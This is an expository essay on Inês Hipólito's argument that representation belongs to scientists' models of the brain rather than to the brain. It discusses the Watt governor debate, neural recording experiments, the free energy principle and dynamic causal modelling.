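# Inês Hipólito's argument for cognition without neural representation

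## Neural representation and the tradition that rejects it

Inês Hipólito, a philosopher of mind and AI, argues in *Cognition Without Neural Representation* (2022) that information and representation belong to scientists' models of the brain, and that nothing justifies attributing them to the brain itself. She calls the usefulness of these models unquestionable, but rejects the idea that neurons, like scientists, construct representations of the world. She instead describes brain activity as a dynamical system.

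Hipólito wrote the paper at Humboldt University's Berlin School of Mind and Brain and has since moved to Macquarie University in Sydney. Her collaborators come from two groups that often disagree. Daniel Hutto and Shaun Gallagher are leading defenders of enactivism, the view that cognition is the activity of a living body engaged with its surroundings and, at its basic level, needs no representations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's group developed active inference, a framework that models a system's perception and action as if the system were reducing its uncertainty about the causes of its sensations. Philosophers who adopt this framework often describe the brain as literally containing models. Hipólito has also held a post at VERSES, an AI company that draws on Friston's work, and in later writing she extends her argument to artificial neural networks.

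In March 2026, the journal's page for the paper showed 14 citations, about 10,300 views and 2,300 downloads, which is modest for four years. Most of the relevant criticism is aimed at the wider position behind the paper, which philosophers have debated since the early 1990s.

### What makes a brain state a representation

Suppose someone sketches a map of a city to find their way across it. The sketch stands for streets they can't see. It has content, which is what a representation conveys about the thing it stands for. In this case, the sketch might show that the second left leads to the river. That content can be wrong, because the correct turn may be the third left. The walker uses the sketch to choose a route, so an error in it can lead them to take a wrong turn.

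Philosophers often use the frog as an example of representation in a nervous system. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire faster when a small, blob-like shape moves across their part of the visual field. The frog responds to that firing in a way suited to catching a bug. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel identifies three parts in any such account: the thing represented (the bug), the state that represents it (the firing), and a user, which is a further process that uses the state to act on the thing.

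The user matters because correlation alone isn't enough for representation. The height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature, but that alone makes it only a natural sign, like smoke, and a natural sign can't be mistaken. Most theorists therefore add that a representation must have the *function* of carrying particular information. They explain this function by selection, meaning that evolution or a designer kept the state because a user could rely on it. This is also why researchers called the frog's cells bug detectors rather than detectors of small moving blobs. The frog uses them to catch bugs, so if a drifting speck sets them off, the firing has misrepresented the speck as a bug.

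Bechtel follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in taking the point further. Suppose a plant has an alarm for radiation leaks but never has a leak. Every alarm is false, and alarms don't correlate with leaks at all, yet each alarm still represents a leak because the people at the plant use it as a sign of one.

A neural representation, as the term is used here, is a state of the nervous system that supposedly stands for something else, can misrepresent it, and guides behaviour by standing for it. One difficulty with this definition is that a sketch map gets its meaning from the walker who uses it, and there is no walker inside the head. Fred Keijzer's *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition* (2002) describes this as a gap between the personal level, where people use maps and words, and the subpersonal level of the mechanisms that make a person work. At the subpersonal level, meaning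 has to come from something other than a person who understands it. One proposal is that it comes from selection for a function, but philosophers have not agreed on this or any other account. Hipólito cites this lack of agreement, quoting the philosopher Frances Egan's remark that computational theorists go on using representational language although nobody has a widely accepted natural basis for content.

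### Why the computational theory of mind needs representations

The computational theory of mind holds that the mind is literally a computing system that operates on representations. Its model is the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads a symbol from a cell, looks up what to do in a table of rules, and either goes on to another instruction or halts. Jerry Fodor, the theory's best-known philosophical defender, held that mental states are symbols, that thinking is the manipulation of those symbols according to rules, and that the brain is the hardware. Cognitivism, the research programme that explains thinking as the processing of internal representations, developed around the same idea.

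In this theory, representations help explain how a physical mechanism could go from one thought to another that follows from it, even though it can respond only to the physical features of its states and not to what they mean. Michael Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, explains why the computer seemed to show how this was possible. A pocket calculator's circuits respond only to voltages, but its makers matched the voltages to numbers and the wiring to the rules of addition, so the voltages that come out stand for the right sum. If the voltages stood for nothing, the machine would still run, but there would be no sum for it to get right. Some philosophers have looked for an account of computation without representation, but the orthodox view is that computation involves representation.

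Bechtel quotes a precise definition of "standing for" by Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence. A symbol X designates a thing Y, relative to some process P, if P takes X as its input and P's behaviour then depends on Y. The process can therefore use the symbol in place of the thing, as when a navigation system plans a route from stored numbers rather than from the roads themselves.

Philosophers disagree about how much the computational theory commits its supporters to. Marcin Miłkowski, who defends it, reduces it to two claims, that brains are mechanisms that process information and that nothing could think without such processing. He thinks nearly all the popular objections rest on uncharitable readings. Hutto, Myin and colleagues accept that scientists use computational models, but they object to the stronger thesis that computational processes are real processes in the head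 and the basis of all cognition, which they sum up as "no cognition without computation". As late as 1990, Newell wrote that there seemed to be no viable alternative.

### Enactivism and dynamical systems

Enactivists think there is one, and it starts from how little of the world an animal needs to carry inside it. Keijzer illustrates this by returning to the example of the city. Someone who walks to work every day doesn't need an inner street plan. They only need to recognise a few corners where the route turns. Between those corners, the street itself marks the route, so they can just follow it.

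Hipólito's enactivism accepts that people who have grown up with symbols and learned to reason with them represent states of affairs, and that scientists who build models do so with great skill. She objects to cognitivists attributing this ability of the whole educated person to neurons. She follows the biologist Humberto Maturana in defining basic cognition in terms of a living system's continuing fit with its environment.

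The mathematics comes from dynamical systems theory. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to rules that depend on their present values and on outside influences. In a swinging pendulum, the quantities are the angle and speed of the swing. Gravity and the length of the rod also affect the motion, but the swing does not alter them. Mathematicians call such outside values parameters. Two systems are coupled when a changing quantity in each is, or determines, a parameter of the other, so that a change in either system affects how the other will change.

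Scott Kelso's experiments on finger-wagging show what this looks like in people. At low speeds, people can wag their two index fingers either in phase or in antiphase, with the fingers moving in opposition. As they speed up, the antiphase pattern becomes unstable, and eventually only the in-phase one remains. When they slow down again, antiphase becomes possible only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it collapsed. Kelso could predict all this from a single equation for the timing of one finger relative to the other, in which nothing corresponds to a command to switch.

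Enactivism and dynamical systems theory are separate, and a researcher can adopt either without the other. Hipólito acknowledges this and wants to combine them.

### The steam-engine governor

Hipólito opens her paper with the question that the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked in the title of a 1995 article: what might cognition be, if not computation? Van Gelder answered with an example from eighteenth-century engineering, the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The example made the dynamical alternative famous, although it doesn't involve a brain.

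Cotton mills needed steam engines whose flywheels turned at a constant speed, even though the steam pressure and the number of machines drawing on the engine varied. A throttle valve controlled the steam supply, but something had to adjust it. Van Gelder first imagines a computational governor, which measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it, and begins again. This device represents the speed as a number and works on that number in a sequence of steps. The blog essay *What else could it be?* (2010) notes in its summary of van Gelder that there is always some delay between measuring and acting. Nothing in the procedure fixes how long the steps should take.

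James Watt's governor is a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel. Two arms with metal balls at their ends hang from hinges on the spindle, and a linkage connects them to the throttle valve. Suppose a few machines in the mill stop work and the load on the engine drops:

1. The flywheel speeds up, and the spindle with it.
2. The faster spin throws the balls outwards and upwards.
3. The rising arms partly close the valve.
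4. Less steam reaches the pistons, and the engine slows.
5. The arms sink and the valve opens a little, while friction at the hinges damps the swings until the speed settles.

All of this happens at once. The numbered steps trace causes around the loop, but no stage finishes and then passes a result to the next.

Van Gelder gives the equation for the arms. If θ is their angle from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine, then

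d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r (dθ/dt)

where n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term on the right throws the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third resists whatever movement they are making. Engine speed appears here as a parameter. In the engine's own equation it is the quantity that changes, and there the valve setting, which depends on θ, is the parameter. The governor and the engine are a coupled pair.

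Van Gelder denies that the arm angle θ represents the engine's speed. He accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it, but engineers can explain the governor completely without using the notion. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation, and strictly there isn't one. When the arms have settled and the engine is running fast enough to lift them, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), so each speed has its own angle. But while the speed is changing, which is when the governor has to correct it, the arms lag behind and the match fails. Van Gelder's deepest reason is that angle and speed determine each other all the time, and "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe that. Wheeler stresses that this argument does not depend on the governor being too crude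 to have representations.

Bechtel thinks the angle plainly represents the speed, and his argument starts from why Watt put the arms there. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so the spindle and arms turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. All three parts are therefore present: the speed, the angle that carries information about it, and the valve mechanism that uses the angle. Bechtel says people explain the device without mentioning representation because it is so simple that most of them see the connection at once. Anyone who didn't would need to be told that the angle registers the speed. The angle lags behind the speed, but he thinks a representation can be late and partly wrong. The angle and the speed also influence each other, but he sees no reason why a state can't both stand for something and help to change it.

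This is a good reply, and it is hard to see how van Gelder could reject it while keeping his own loose definition. It looks strained only in how it treats the lag. *What else could it be?* points out that the valve moves smoothly even when the speed jumps, because the arms respond gradually. If so, Bechtel has to count the lag as partial error even though it helps the governor work.

Van Gelder's defenders do better to define representation more narrowly. Keijzer argues that cognitive scientists introduced representations to explain how an animal manages when its senses give it too little information, not merely to label inner states that vary with outer ones. Their answer, which goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, was that the animal uses an internal model. It translates the situation into symbols, works out on the symbols what will happen, and translates the result back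 into action. Keijzer's illustration is a toy robot built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, which roams a table top with no sensor for the edge. Its main wheels drive two small wheels underneath it over a piece of sandpaper cut to the shape of the table, so that the small wheels' position on the paper always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets the ridge at the paper's edge, an alarm rings. The sandpaper stands in for a table that the robot cannot detect. The arms of Watt's governor do nothing comparable, because they work only while the flywheel is driving them.

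The governor has no representations by this stricter test, but that gives only limited support to the case against representation. The frog's retinal cells would probably fail the test too, so it excludes much of what neuroscientists call representation without refuting it. Nor does the test rule out representations in the cases their defenders care about most, such as planning a journey or weighing a decision, where people think about things that are absent. Bechtel declines to argue for representations of that higher kind, and accepts that dynamicists are right to ask, case by case, whether an explanation needs them.

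Anthony Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, distinguished the claim that cognitive systems contain no representations from the claim that the best explanations of them can do without the notion. Chemero, who is sympathetic to the dynamicists, gives reasons to think that the first claim is false, on assumptions both sides share, but that the second may yet be true. Van Gelder himself, writing with Robert Port in 1995, allowed that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system can have representational status. The equation for the governor's arms is the same whether or not θ stands for anything. Hipólito therefore cannot show that the brain lacks representations just by writing down its dynamics, and her case depends on a separate argument about what we may infer about a system from a model of it.

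## Why a property of a brain model need not be a property of the brain

Hipólito's argument about models begins with what neuroscientists do with brain scans. A scanner picks up changes in blood flow, and researchers want to know what brain activity caused them. They propose a theory, for example that one region drives another, and check how well it accounts for the recordings. In *Cognition Without Neural Representation*, Hipólito writes the result as SM = D + T: a scientific model is data plus a theory of how the data arose. Her argument then has five steps:

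1. A scientific model of the brain is data plus a theory of how the brain produced the data.
2. Brain activity is the thing scientists want to explain. It is not itself data plus a theory about data.
3. A model of the brain and the activity of the brain are therefore different things, and neither reduces to the other.
4. If two things differ in this way, a property of one need not be a property of the other.
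5. So even if the model contains representations, it does not follow that the brain does.

Hipólito leaves the fourth step unstated, but the conclusion depends on it.

She adds that scientists also use computational models to predict the weather and the behaviour of societies. When a forecaster simulates a storm on a computer, nobody concludes that the storm is computing. If a good computational model were enough to show that its target computes, it would show this about storms too. Anyone who draws this conclusion only about brains therefore needs a further reason.

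### Four models and a warning from Shannon

Hipólito thinks philosophers have made this mistake several times, each time with the best computational model of the day. The first was Turing's machine, which Fodor took literally. In his version, separate modules process their own symbols quickly and automatically, then pass the results to a central system.

In the 1980s connectionists turned to networks of simple units that pass activation to one another. These networks simulated perception and movement well, using patterns of activation spread over many units instead of looking up symbols in a list. Connectionists who took the networks as literal descriptions of the brain concluded that mental representations are patterns of activation in the brain.

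The next theory, predictive coding, holds that the brain constantly generates a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict sensory input, and corrects it when the prediction fails. The correction follows a rule from Bayesian statistics that specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes a prediction machine sealed inside the skull, while Andy Clark keeps the representations in the theory to a minimum. Hipólito's objection applies to both because they treat the machinery of the scientists' model as something the brain has.

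She criticizes active inference less harshly because Friston words his claims more carefully. In 2013 he wrote that the internal states of a living system "will appear to model" their world. Hipólito accepts active inference as a way of building models. She denies that every system it can model literally performs inference, and says that anyone who believes this needs a separate philosophical argument.

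The idea of neural representation came only partly from computing, despite what this history suggests. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, trace it to the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who proposed what neuroscientists now call motor representations in the 1860s, almost a century before the cognitive revolution. Ideas also passed from the study of brains to computing, as when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical devices in 1943. In any case, a theory with a dubious origin can still be correct.

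Hipólito also cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In a short 1956 article, "The Bandwagon", Shannon warned researchers in other fields that a few exciting words such as "information" and "entropy" would not solve all their problems. He said the theory's basic results had a very specific purpose, which might not be relevant to psychology. Hipólito takes this to mean that information theory does not apply to human brains, but Shannon left that question to experiment. If a person sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, he wrote, "this is an experimental and not a mathematical fact", and researchers must test it in many situations. Shannon therefore supports her against anyone who argues from the mathematics alone.

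### Computation as energy transfer

Hipólito has a separate argument about the word "computation". The mathematician John von Neumann defined computing as operating on numbers according to a predetermined plan, and she thinks nothing in a brain fits that description. She cites a 2019 study by Santosh Manicka and Michael Levin, whose model of electrical signalling between non-neural cells could compute. From this she argues:

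1. Neural activity is a neurochemical transfer of energy.
2. Non-neural living structures compute.
3. Neural structures compute.
4. Therefore computation is a neurochemical transfer of energy.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first and third premises attribute two things to neural tissue without showing that they are identical. A printed novel is ink on paper and it also tells a story, but storytelling isn't ink on paper. The second premise counts against the conclusion, because if tissue without neurons can compute, then computation can't be *neuro*chemistry. The evidence for that premise is Manicka and Levin's result, which concerns a model. Hipólito moves from the model to living tissue, which is the kind of inference she forbids elsewhere.

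Hipólito draws a more modest conclusion, that if "computation" has to cover every scale of living tissue, the word must mean something very unlike what a computer does. This is more plausible, but a broad category can still have distinctive members. Piccinini, for example, holds in *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* that neural computation is a kind of its own.

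Hipólito borrows the example of a tennis player from Friston, Clark and others. Hitting a ball transfers energy from arm to racket to ball, and on this view it would be odd to call that an input to the ball. This seems right for tennis, but describing a system in terms of energy leaves open whether it also computes. Energy flows through a pocket calculator too, and the calculator still adds. Hipólito's main argument does not depend on the tennis example.

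### How much the main argument rules out

The five steps block the inference from a property of a brain model to a property of the brain. But a map with English place names doesn't show whether the people who live there speak English, and similarly Hipólito's argument gives no reason to think that brains lack representations. She sometimes writes as though it did, for instance when she says that representation is "not to be found in the brain".

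The argument also fails to distinguish two ways in which a model can involve representation. A model of the heart represents the heart, but it does not follow that the heart represents anything. When a neuroscientist says that certain cells represent movement, however, the representation is part of T, the theory of how the data arose, and T may be true. If a theory of the heart includes a valve that closes under pressure, and the evidence supports that part of the theory, cardiologists conclude that there is such a valve. Hipólito's equation gives no reason to treat representations differently, so whether to conclude that the cells represent movement also depends on whether the evidence supports that part of T.

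Her comparison with the weather can be answered in a similar way. An animal's brain seems to use some of its states to steer the animal's behaviour towards other things, whereas nothing in a storm uses a pattern of air pressure in this way. If this difference is real, it could be the further reason she asks for.

Her argument works best against symbols. Only a convention connects the word "river" with a river, so when a modeller labels a brain state with a symbol, nothing in the brain need correspond to the label. At one point Hipólito limits her conclusion to "symbolic representational properties". But many neuroscientists no longer think of representations as symbols. Williams and Colling (2018), in *From symbols to icons*, describe a dramatic shift towards representations that share the structure of what they represent, as a map does. For example, points close together on the retina activate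 places close together in the primary visual cortex. An experimenter can measure that layout in the tissue, so it isn't merely a feature of a model. A shared layout isn't enough for representation, because many things resemble each other without standing for each other. Defenders of the idea also require that the organism exploit the resemblance and that it can go wrong by doing so.

### The experimental case for neural representation

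Thomson, a neuroscientist, and Piccinini, a philosopher, think the debate has started in the wrong place. In their view, neuroscientists observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so they don't have to infer them from a model. They look for three things in a sensory signal: it must carry information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals must map onto a range of similar outside states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour.

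One of their cases is area MT, a region of the visual cortex in monkeys and other primates. The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment, most of which researchers carried out between 1984 and 1992:

- **Recording.** Electrodes beside single cells showed that almost all MT cells respond to movement, and that individual cells strongly prefer one direction. Cells with similar preferences sit together in columns. Their activity correlated strongly with how well monkeys judged the direction of a moving stimulus.
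- **Stimulation.** Researchers passed a small current into a single place in MT while a monkey was making such a judgement. The monkey's answers shifted towards the direction that the cells there preferred.
- **Inactivation.** When researchers shut MT down chemically, monkeys became much worse at judging motion. They did as well as before on other visual tasks.

The stimulation experiment is the most telling because its result looks a lot like misrepresentation. The current biased the monkeys towards reporting motion that was not on the screen, and the experimenters could predict the direction of the error from what the cells normally respond to.

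MT cells respond to something the monkey is looking at, so they would not meet Keijzer's stricter demand that a representation stand in for something the senses can't supply. Cells recorded in a memory experiment come closer to meeting it. A monkey stares at a central mark while a cue flashes elsewhere on the screen. After a delay, usually between 1 and 40 seconds, the mark disappears, and the monkey earns a reward by looking where the cue was. Thomson and Piccinini report that most individual cells in the prefrontal cortex stay active through the delay, and that their activity depends on where the cue appeared. The cells might only be preparing the eye movement, so researchers have devised versions of the task that separate memory from movement.

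Hipólito's five steps don't undermine these results, since nobody obtained them by assuming that the brain has the properties of a model. She can still question how to interpret them. She quotes Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda, who studied the brain activity that accompanies smell and found "nothing intrinsically representational about this dynamic process until the observer intrudes". On their view, the experimenter sees both the odour and the activity, and decides that the activity represents the odour.

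Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies to Thomson and Piccinini and rejects their claim that representations are no longer theoretical posits. Their own definition gives some support to Drayson, because it requires a sensory system to have the *function* of producing signals that carry information. Electrodes do not measure functions, and Thomson and Piccinini's three laboratory criteria do not include functions. Experimenters observe firing, its correlation with motion, and its effect on behaviour. They need a theory of content to conclude from these observations that the firing is a representation.

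Still, the rest of the monkey's brain relies on MT to deal with moving things whether or not anyone is recording from it, so this use does not depend on the experimenter. If information, an orderly mapping and use are enough for content, the MT experiments show neural representation about as well as an experiment could, but they don't show it if content needs something more, such as being strictly true or false.

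Hipólito's other reply is that there is no agreed account of content. She had set out this problem in *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020), written with the philosopher Maxwell Ramstead and Friston, which lists four conditions for such an account. It should fit scientific practice, allow for error, specify which content a given state has, and explain content without presupposing it. They think every attempt so far has failed the last condition. But the lack of an agreed theory is weak evidence that content doesn't exist. Biologists, for example, had good evidence for genes long before they knew what genes were made of.

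### Egan's deflationary view

Frances Egan keeps the word "representation" but gives it a much smaller role in explanation. In her view, a computational theory explains a mental ability by identifying the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. The theory also specifies the algorithm, the structures it works on, the processes that change those structures, and the conditions in which the mechanism normally operates. When scientists add that a structure represents an edge or a face, they supply what Egan calls a gloss. The mathematics explains the ability, and the gloss helps people see how the two are related.

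If a circuit that keeps a running total of its inputs is part of the system that moves the eyes, scientists might say the total represents where the eyes are pointing. In another system, the same circuit would compute the same sum, but they would describe it differently. Egan considers the sum essential to what the circuit is, but not the description in terms of eyes.

Egan's view partly supports Hipólito's argument. It lets neuroscientists talk about representations in area MT without claiming that the cells carry content. It also weakens the argument from successful models, because a theory's success is no evidence for content if the theory works equally well without it. But Egan is a realist about computation. Her account requires the brain to contain structures that really carry out mathematical functions, and Hipólito rejects this as firmly as she rejects content. Hipólito quotes Egan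 on the lack of a foundation for content without adopting the rest of her view.

### Realism, instrumentalism and the free energy principle

Most critics of this position are not replying to the 2022 paper. Thomson and Piccinini, for example, wrote four years before it. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery do reply to Hipólito by name, but they address her later commentary, *Representation Crisis* (2024), which discusses their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists are unsure which brain activity involves representations. In *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, they observe that she seems keen to keep the concept of representation, and wonder how radical her proposal is. She keeps it for people but not for neurons. They also raise the possibility, which she hadn't considered, that a vague concept may be useful because researchers in different fields can share it.

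The larger dispute concerns the free energy principle, the mathematics behind active inference. It separates the states inside a thing (μ) from the states outside it (η) by a boundary (b), known as a Markov blanket, through which each influences the other. Given such a boundary, the average internal state is systematically related to the average external state. A scientist can therefore treat the internal states as encoding a probability distribution, q(η), over what is outside. The free energy F is then

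F = D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b, μ)] − log p(b, μ)

The first term measures how far q is from the true probabilities. The second, called surprisal, is large when the system is in a state that is improbable for it, such as being on land for a fish. Since the first term is never negative, keeping F low also keeps surprisal low. Instrumentalists hold that this is a useful way to describe an organism, but that the organism itself doesn't calculate these quantities.

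In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson criticize two papers that Hipólito co-wrote in 2020, one with Thomas van Es and the other with Ramstead and Friston. They accuse Hipólito and her co-authors of assuming that a realist must take every part of a model as literally true, and argue that realists have never had to do so. Galileo reasoned about frictionless planes, which don't exist, and still discovered how real objects move. A good model typically mixes real things with convenient fictions, and its predictive success gives some reason to think it describes part of the world correctly.

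The five steps of the 2022 argument don't commit this fallacy, because they never appeal to a model's inaccuracy. Hipólito comes closer to it near the end of the paper, when she says that her own preferred model doesn't represent the brain because it has far fewer dimensions than the brain's activity. A realist would reply that a simplified description can still be a description. But this kind of realism is not enough to defend neural representation. Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves treat the theory's neurons as real and its free energy as an abstraction, and they would still need to show that representational content is real in the way neurons are.

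Hipólito's 2020 paper with Ramstead and Friston is more accommodating to representation than her 2022 paper. The three begin with Egan's account and argue that the free energy principle makes the gloss unnecessary. If a system's internal states always encode a probability distribution over external ones, then a kind of meaning comes with the system's dynamics, and no experimenter has to add it. They prefer to call these states "phenotypic" rather than neural, since the whole body has them. They also deny that such states are true or false as sentences are, although a distribution can be more or less accurate. They call their position both an organism-centred fictionalism and a nuanced realism. Kirchhoff and colleagues find that combination incoherent, and it is hard to disagree, since the paper concludes that some bodily states really do carry content.

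Seventeen months later, Hipólito wrote that only a philosophical argument could justify moving from "active inference can model this system" to "this system performs inference". The 2020 paper was an attempt to supply much of that argument. In 2022 she neither cites it nor explains what is wrong with it.

Her former co-authors have gone further in the other direction. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) answer the general charge that users of the free energy principle mistake the map for the territory. They describe the principle as a map of the part of the territory that itself behaves like a map. In their view, the scientist's model and the organism's model are at different levels, so nobody has confused the two. But this conclusion relies on a very thin notion of representation, on which anything that can be modelled as estimating a quantity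 represents it. They accept that, at some level of description, most things qualify. Hipólito meant her comparison with the weather as an objection to her opponents, but Ramstead and colleagues can simply agree that storms represent their surroundings too. Representation then no longer distinguishes brains from other things, or explains anything about brains in particular.

Hipólito answers the dispute in a short commentary with van Es, *Free Energy Pragmatics* (2022). They point out that philosophers have used the free energy principle to support radically opposed accounts of what minds are. They conclude that nobody should expect it to reveal what objectively exists, and recommend treating it as a tool whose models need empirical tests. Commenting on the same article in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz prefer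 a continuum between reading the mathematics as a tool and reading it as a description.

The commentary's instrumentalism means Hipólito doesn't have to find free energy or Bayesian inference inside the brain, but it also limits what she can say against representation. If models of this kind don't show what exists, they can't show that representations don't exist. The same limit would have to apply to a model that describes the brain as a dynamical system.

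## Brain activity described as a dynamical system

Hipólito thinks that a definition of cognition should come before any modelling and should rest on what an observer can see a living thing do.

### Maturana's definition of cognition

Maturana defined cognition as a living system's capacity to operate "in dynamic structural congruence" with its medium, meaning its surroundings. The two are congruent when the organism keeps changing in ways that suit the changes around it, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food. From this definition Hipólito builds a short argument in *Cognition Without Neural Representation*:

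1. A system that shows adequate cognitive behaviour is cognitive.
2. Behaviour is adequate if the system's dynamics are congruent with those of its medium.
3. The system maintains itself by being congruent with its medium.
4. Therefore the system is cognitive.

The first premise is circular, because nobody could identify *cognitive* behaviour without already knowing what cognition is. Maturana avoids this by referring only to adequate behaviour. With that change, the first two premises are enough for the conclusion once someone has observed the behaviour, and the third is unnecessary. But the first two also imply that a thermostat is cognitive, since its switching fits the room's temperature well. A thermostat doesn't keep itself in existence by turning on the heating, so Hipólito can exclude it by treating the third premise as a further condition on being cognitive.

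Plants still meet that condition. In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) describe eucalyptus trees that stop other trees from growing nearby and increase their own rainfall from coastal fog. Skarda and Freeman contrast living things with storms, which also organise themselves but don't act to preserve themselves. This contrast weakens Hipólito's comparison between brains and the weather, because scientists on her own side give a reason to treat the two differently.

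Maturana's definition is too broad to explain what a brain adds. Skarda and Freeman answer that a brain controls bodily movement, for purposes such as searching, escaping and reproducing. Some animals might use inner maps to do this. A rat that stayed alive by using such a map would be operating in congruence with its medium, and so would count as cognitive. The definition therefore allows cognition without representation but doesn't rule representation out.

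The definition also depends on an observer. Maturana writes that when we see a living system behave in a way we consider adequate, "we claim that it knows". Hipólito objects to neural representation partly because the experimenter supplies it, and the same objection would apply to cognition. She could answer that whether an organism stays alive does not depend on anyone's opinion, which is another reason to give the third premise a real role.

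### Freeman and Skarda's experiments on smell

Hipólito's main evidence that neuroscientists can study perception without representations comes from Freeman's laboratory at Berkeley. Skarda and Freeman report an experiment in which researchers attached a grid of 64 electrodes to the left olfactory bulb of each of five thirsty rabbits. The bulb is the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose, and the grid covered about a fifth of its surface. The rabbits learned to lick when they smelled an odour that was followed by water two seconds later, and they only sniffed at a second odour that came without water.

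When a rabbit inhaled a familiar odour, the irregular activity in its olfactory bulb gave way to a short burst of more regular waves. All 64 electrodes recorded the same waveform. Freeman (1991) explains in *The Physiology of Perception* that this waveform varied from sniff to sniff even when the odour didn't. Only the height of the waves at each electrode identified the odour. Plotted over the surface of the bulb, the heights formed something like a contour map, and no small group of electrodes was enough to distinguish the odours. The maps distinguished the two odours in four of the five rabbits. The fifth rabbit failed to tell the odours apart, and its maps didn't distinguish them either.

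When the researchers introduced a new rewarded odour, or stopped giving water after an old one, the whole set of maps shifted. Freeman gives the example of a rabbit whose stable map for sawdust changed after the rabbit learned to recognise banana. He concludes that experience shapes the bulb's activity more than the stimulus does. He also writes that an odour's map changes strikingly when its reward changes, but the 1987 paper reports that such changes were only 7% of the ordinary variation between sessions with the same training.

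Skarda and Freeman explain the maps with attractors. An attractor is a state or pattern that a dynamical system settles into from many starting points, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. They propose that each odour a rabbit has learned has its own attractor, which training creates by strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together. Between sniffs the bulb's activity is chaotic, which means it looks random but follows fixed rules. A sniff of a familiar odour moves the bulb's activity into that odour's attractor, while an unfamiliar odour leaves it in a disorderly state from which a new pattern can form. On this account, a rabbit recognises a smell without searching a memory store or following a program.

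These findings are stronger evidence against symbols than against representation. In 1987 Skarda and Freeman wrote of "odor-specific information" encoded in the bulb. By 1990, in *Representations*, they pointed out that biologists had traditionally used terms such as "receptor field" and "command", which suggest a dynamic process rather than symbolic content. The shifting maps give Skarda and Freeman a reason to prefer these terms, since if a rabbit has no fixed pattern for sawdust, nothing in its bulb works like a word for sawdust.

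But a code can change and still be a code, just as a library can reshelve every book when a new one arrives and keep using shelf numbers if it updates the catalogue. In a commentary printed with Skarda and Freeman's article, the computer scientist John Barnden raised a related objection, asking why the bulb's patterns couldn't be regarded as symbols that the rest of the brain uses. He also noted that an engineer could describe a computer running a program by its electronics, without mentioning symbols. To answer him, researchers would need to know what later stages of the brain do with these patterns. The researchers in the rabbit experiment recorded the patterns, but they didn't impose one artificially and check whether it caused a predictable mistake, as others did with motion in area MT.

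### How dynamic causal modelling works

Hipólito uses dynamic causal modelling (DCM) to describe human brain activity in dynamical terms. DCM is a statistical method for estimating from brain recordings how strongly regions influence one another. Neuroscientists call this directed influence effective connectivity, and Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, describe DCM as the predominant method for inferring it from brain imaging. Functional connectivity, by contrast, is only a correlation between regions whose activity rises and falls together. *Dynamic effective connectivity in resting state fMRI* points out that this can happen because both regions receive the same input, even if neither affects the other. For example, activity in two visual areas might be correlated because both respond to the same flashing light.

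Take two regions with activity levels x₁ and x₂, and a stimulus u that reaches only the first:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u

dx₂/dt = 0.2x₁ − x₂

The terms −x₁ and −x₂ make each region's activity die away if nothing sustains it. The first region drives the second with strength 0.2, and the second drives the first with strength 0.5. If the stimulus stays on at u = 1, the activity stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The second equation then gives x₂ = 0.2x₁. Substituting this into the first gives x₁ = 1/0.9, so the regions settle at x₁ ≈ 1.11 and x₂ ≈ 0.22. Without the link from the second region to the first, they settle at 1 and 0.2.

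In a real study, researchers don't know these strengths in advance. They start from a general equation, which *Feedback from lateral occipital cortex to V1/V2 triggers object completion* gives as

dz/dt = Az + Σ uⱼBⱼz + Cu

where z lists the activity of all the regions, A contains the standing connections between them, and C contains the direct effects of the stimuli. Each B describes how an experimental condition, such as paying attention, changes the connections. If attention raised the link from the first region to the second from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the two regions above would settle at 1.25 and 0.5. Further equations convert neural activity into the blood-flow signal that a scanner records. A computer then estimates which connection strengths would best account for the actual recordings. As Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2010), in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling*,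 explain, the neuronal states themselves are hidden, so researchers have to infer them.

Researchers may also want to know whether the return link exists. They can't determine this from the settled values, because a model without the link would also reach 1.11 and 0.22 if the stimulus had a slightly stronger effect on the first region. But with the return link, activity dies away more slowly after the stimulus stops.

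They choose between the versions by comparing their model evidence, which is the probability of the recorded data under a model, averaged over the connection strengths the model allowed in advance. The averaging penalises needless flexibility, because a model that allows for many different recordings assigns each a lower probability. If the natural logarithm of the evidence is 3 higher for the version with the return link, the data are e³, or about 20, times as probable under that version. If the two versions seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 20 to 1 in favour of the link.

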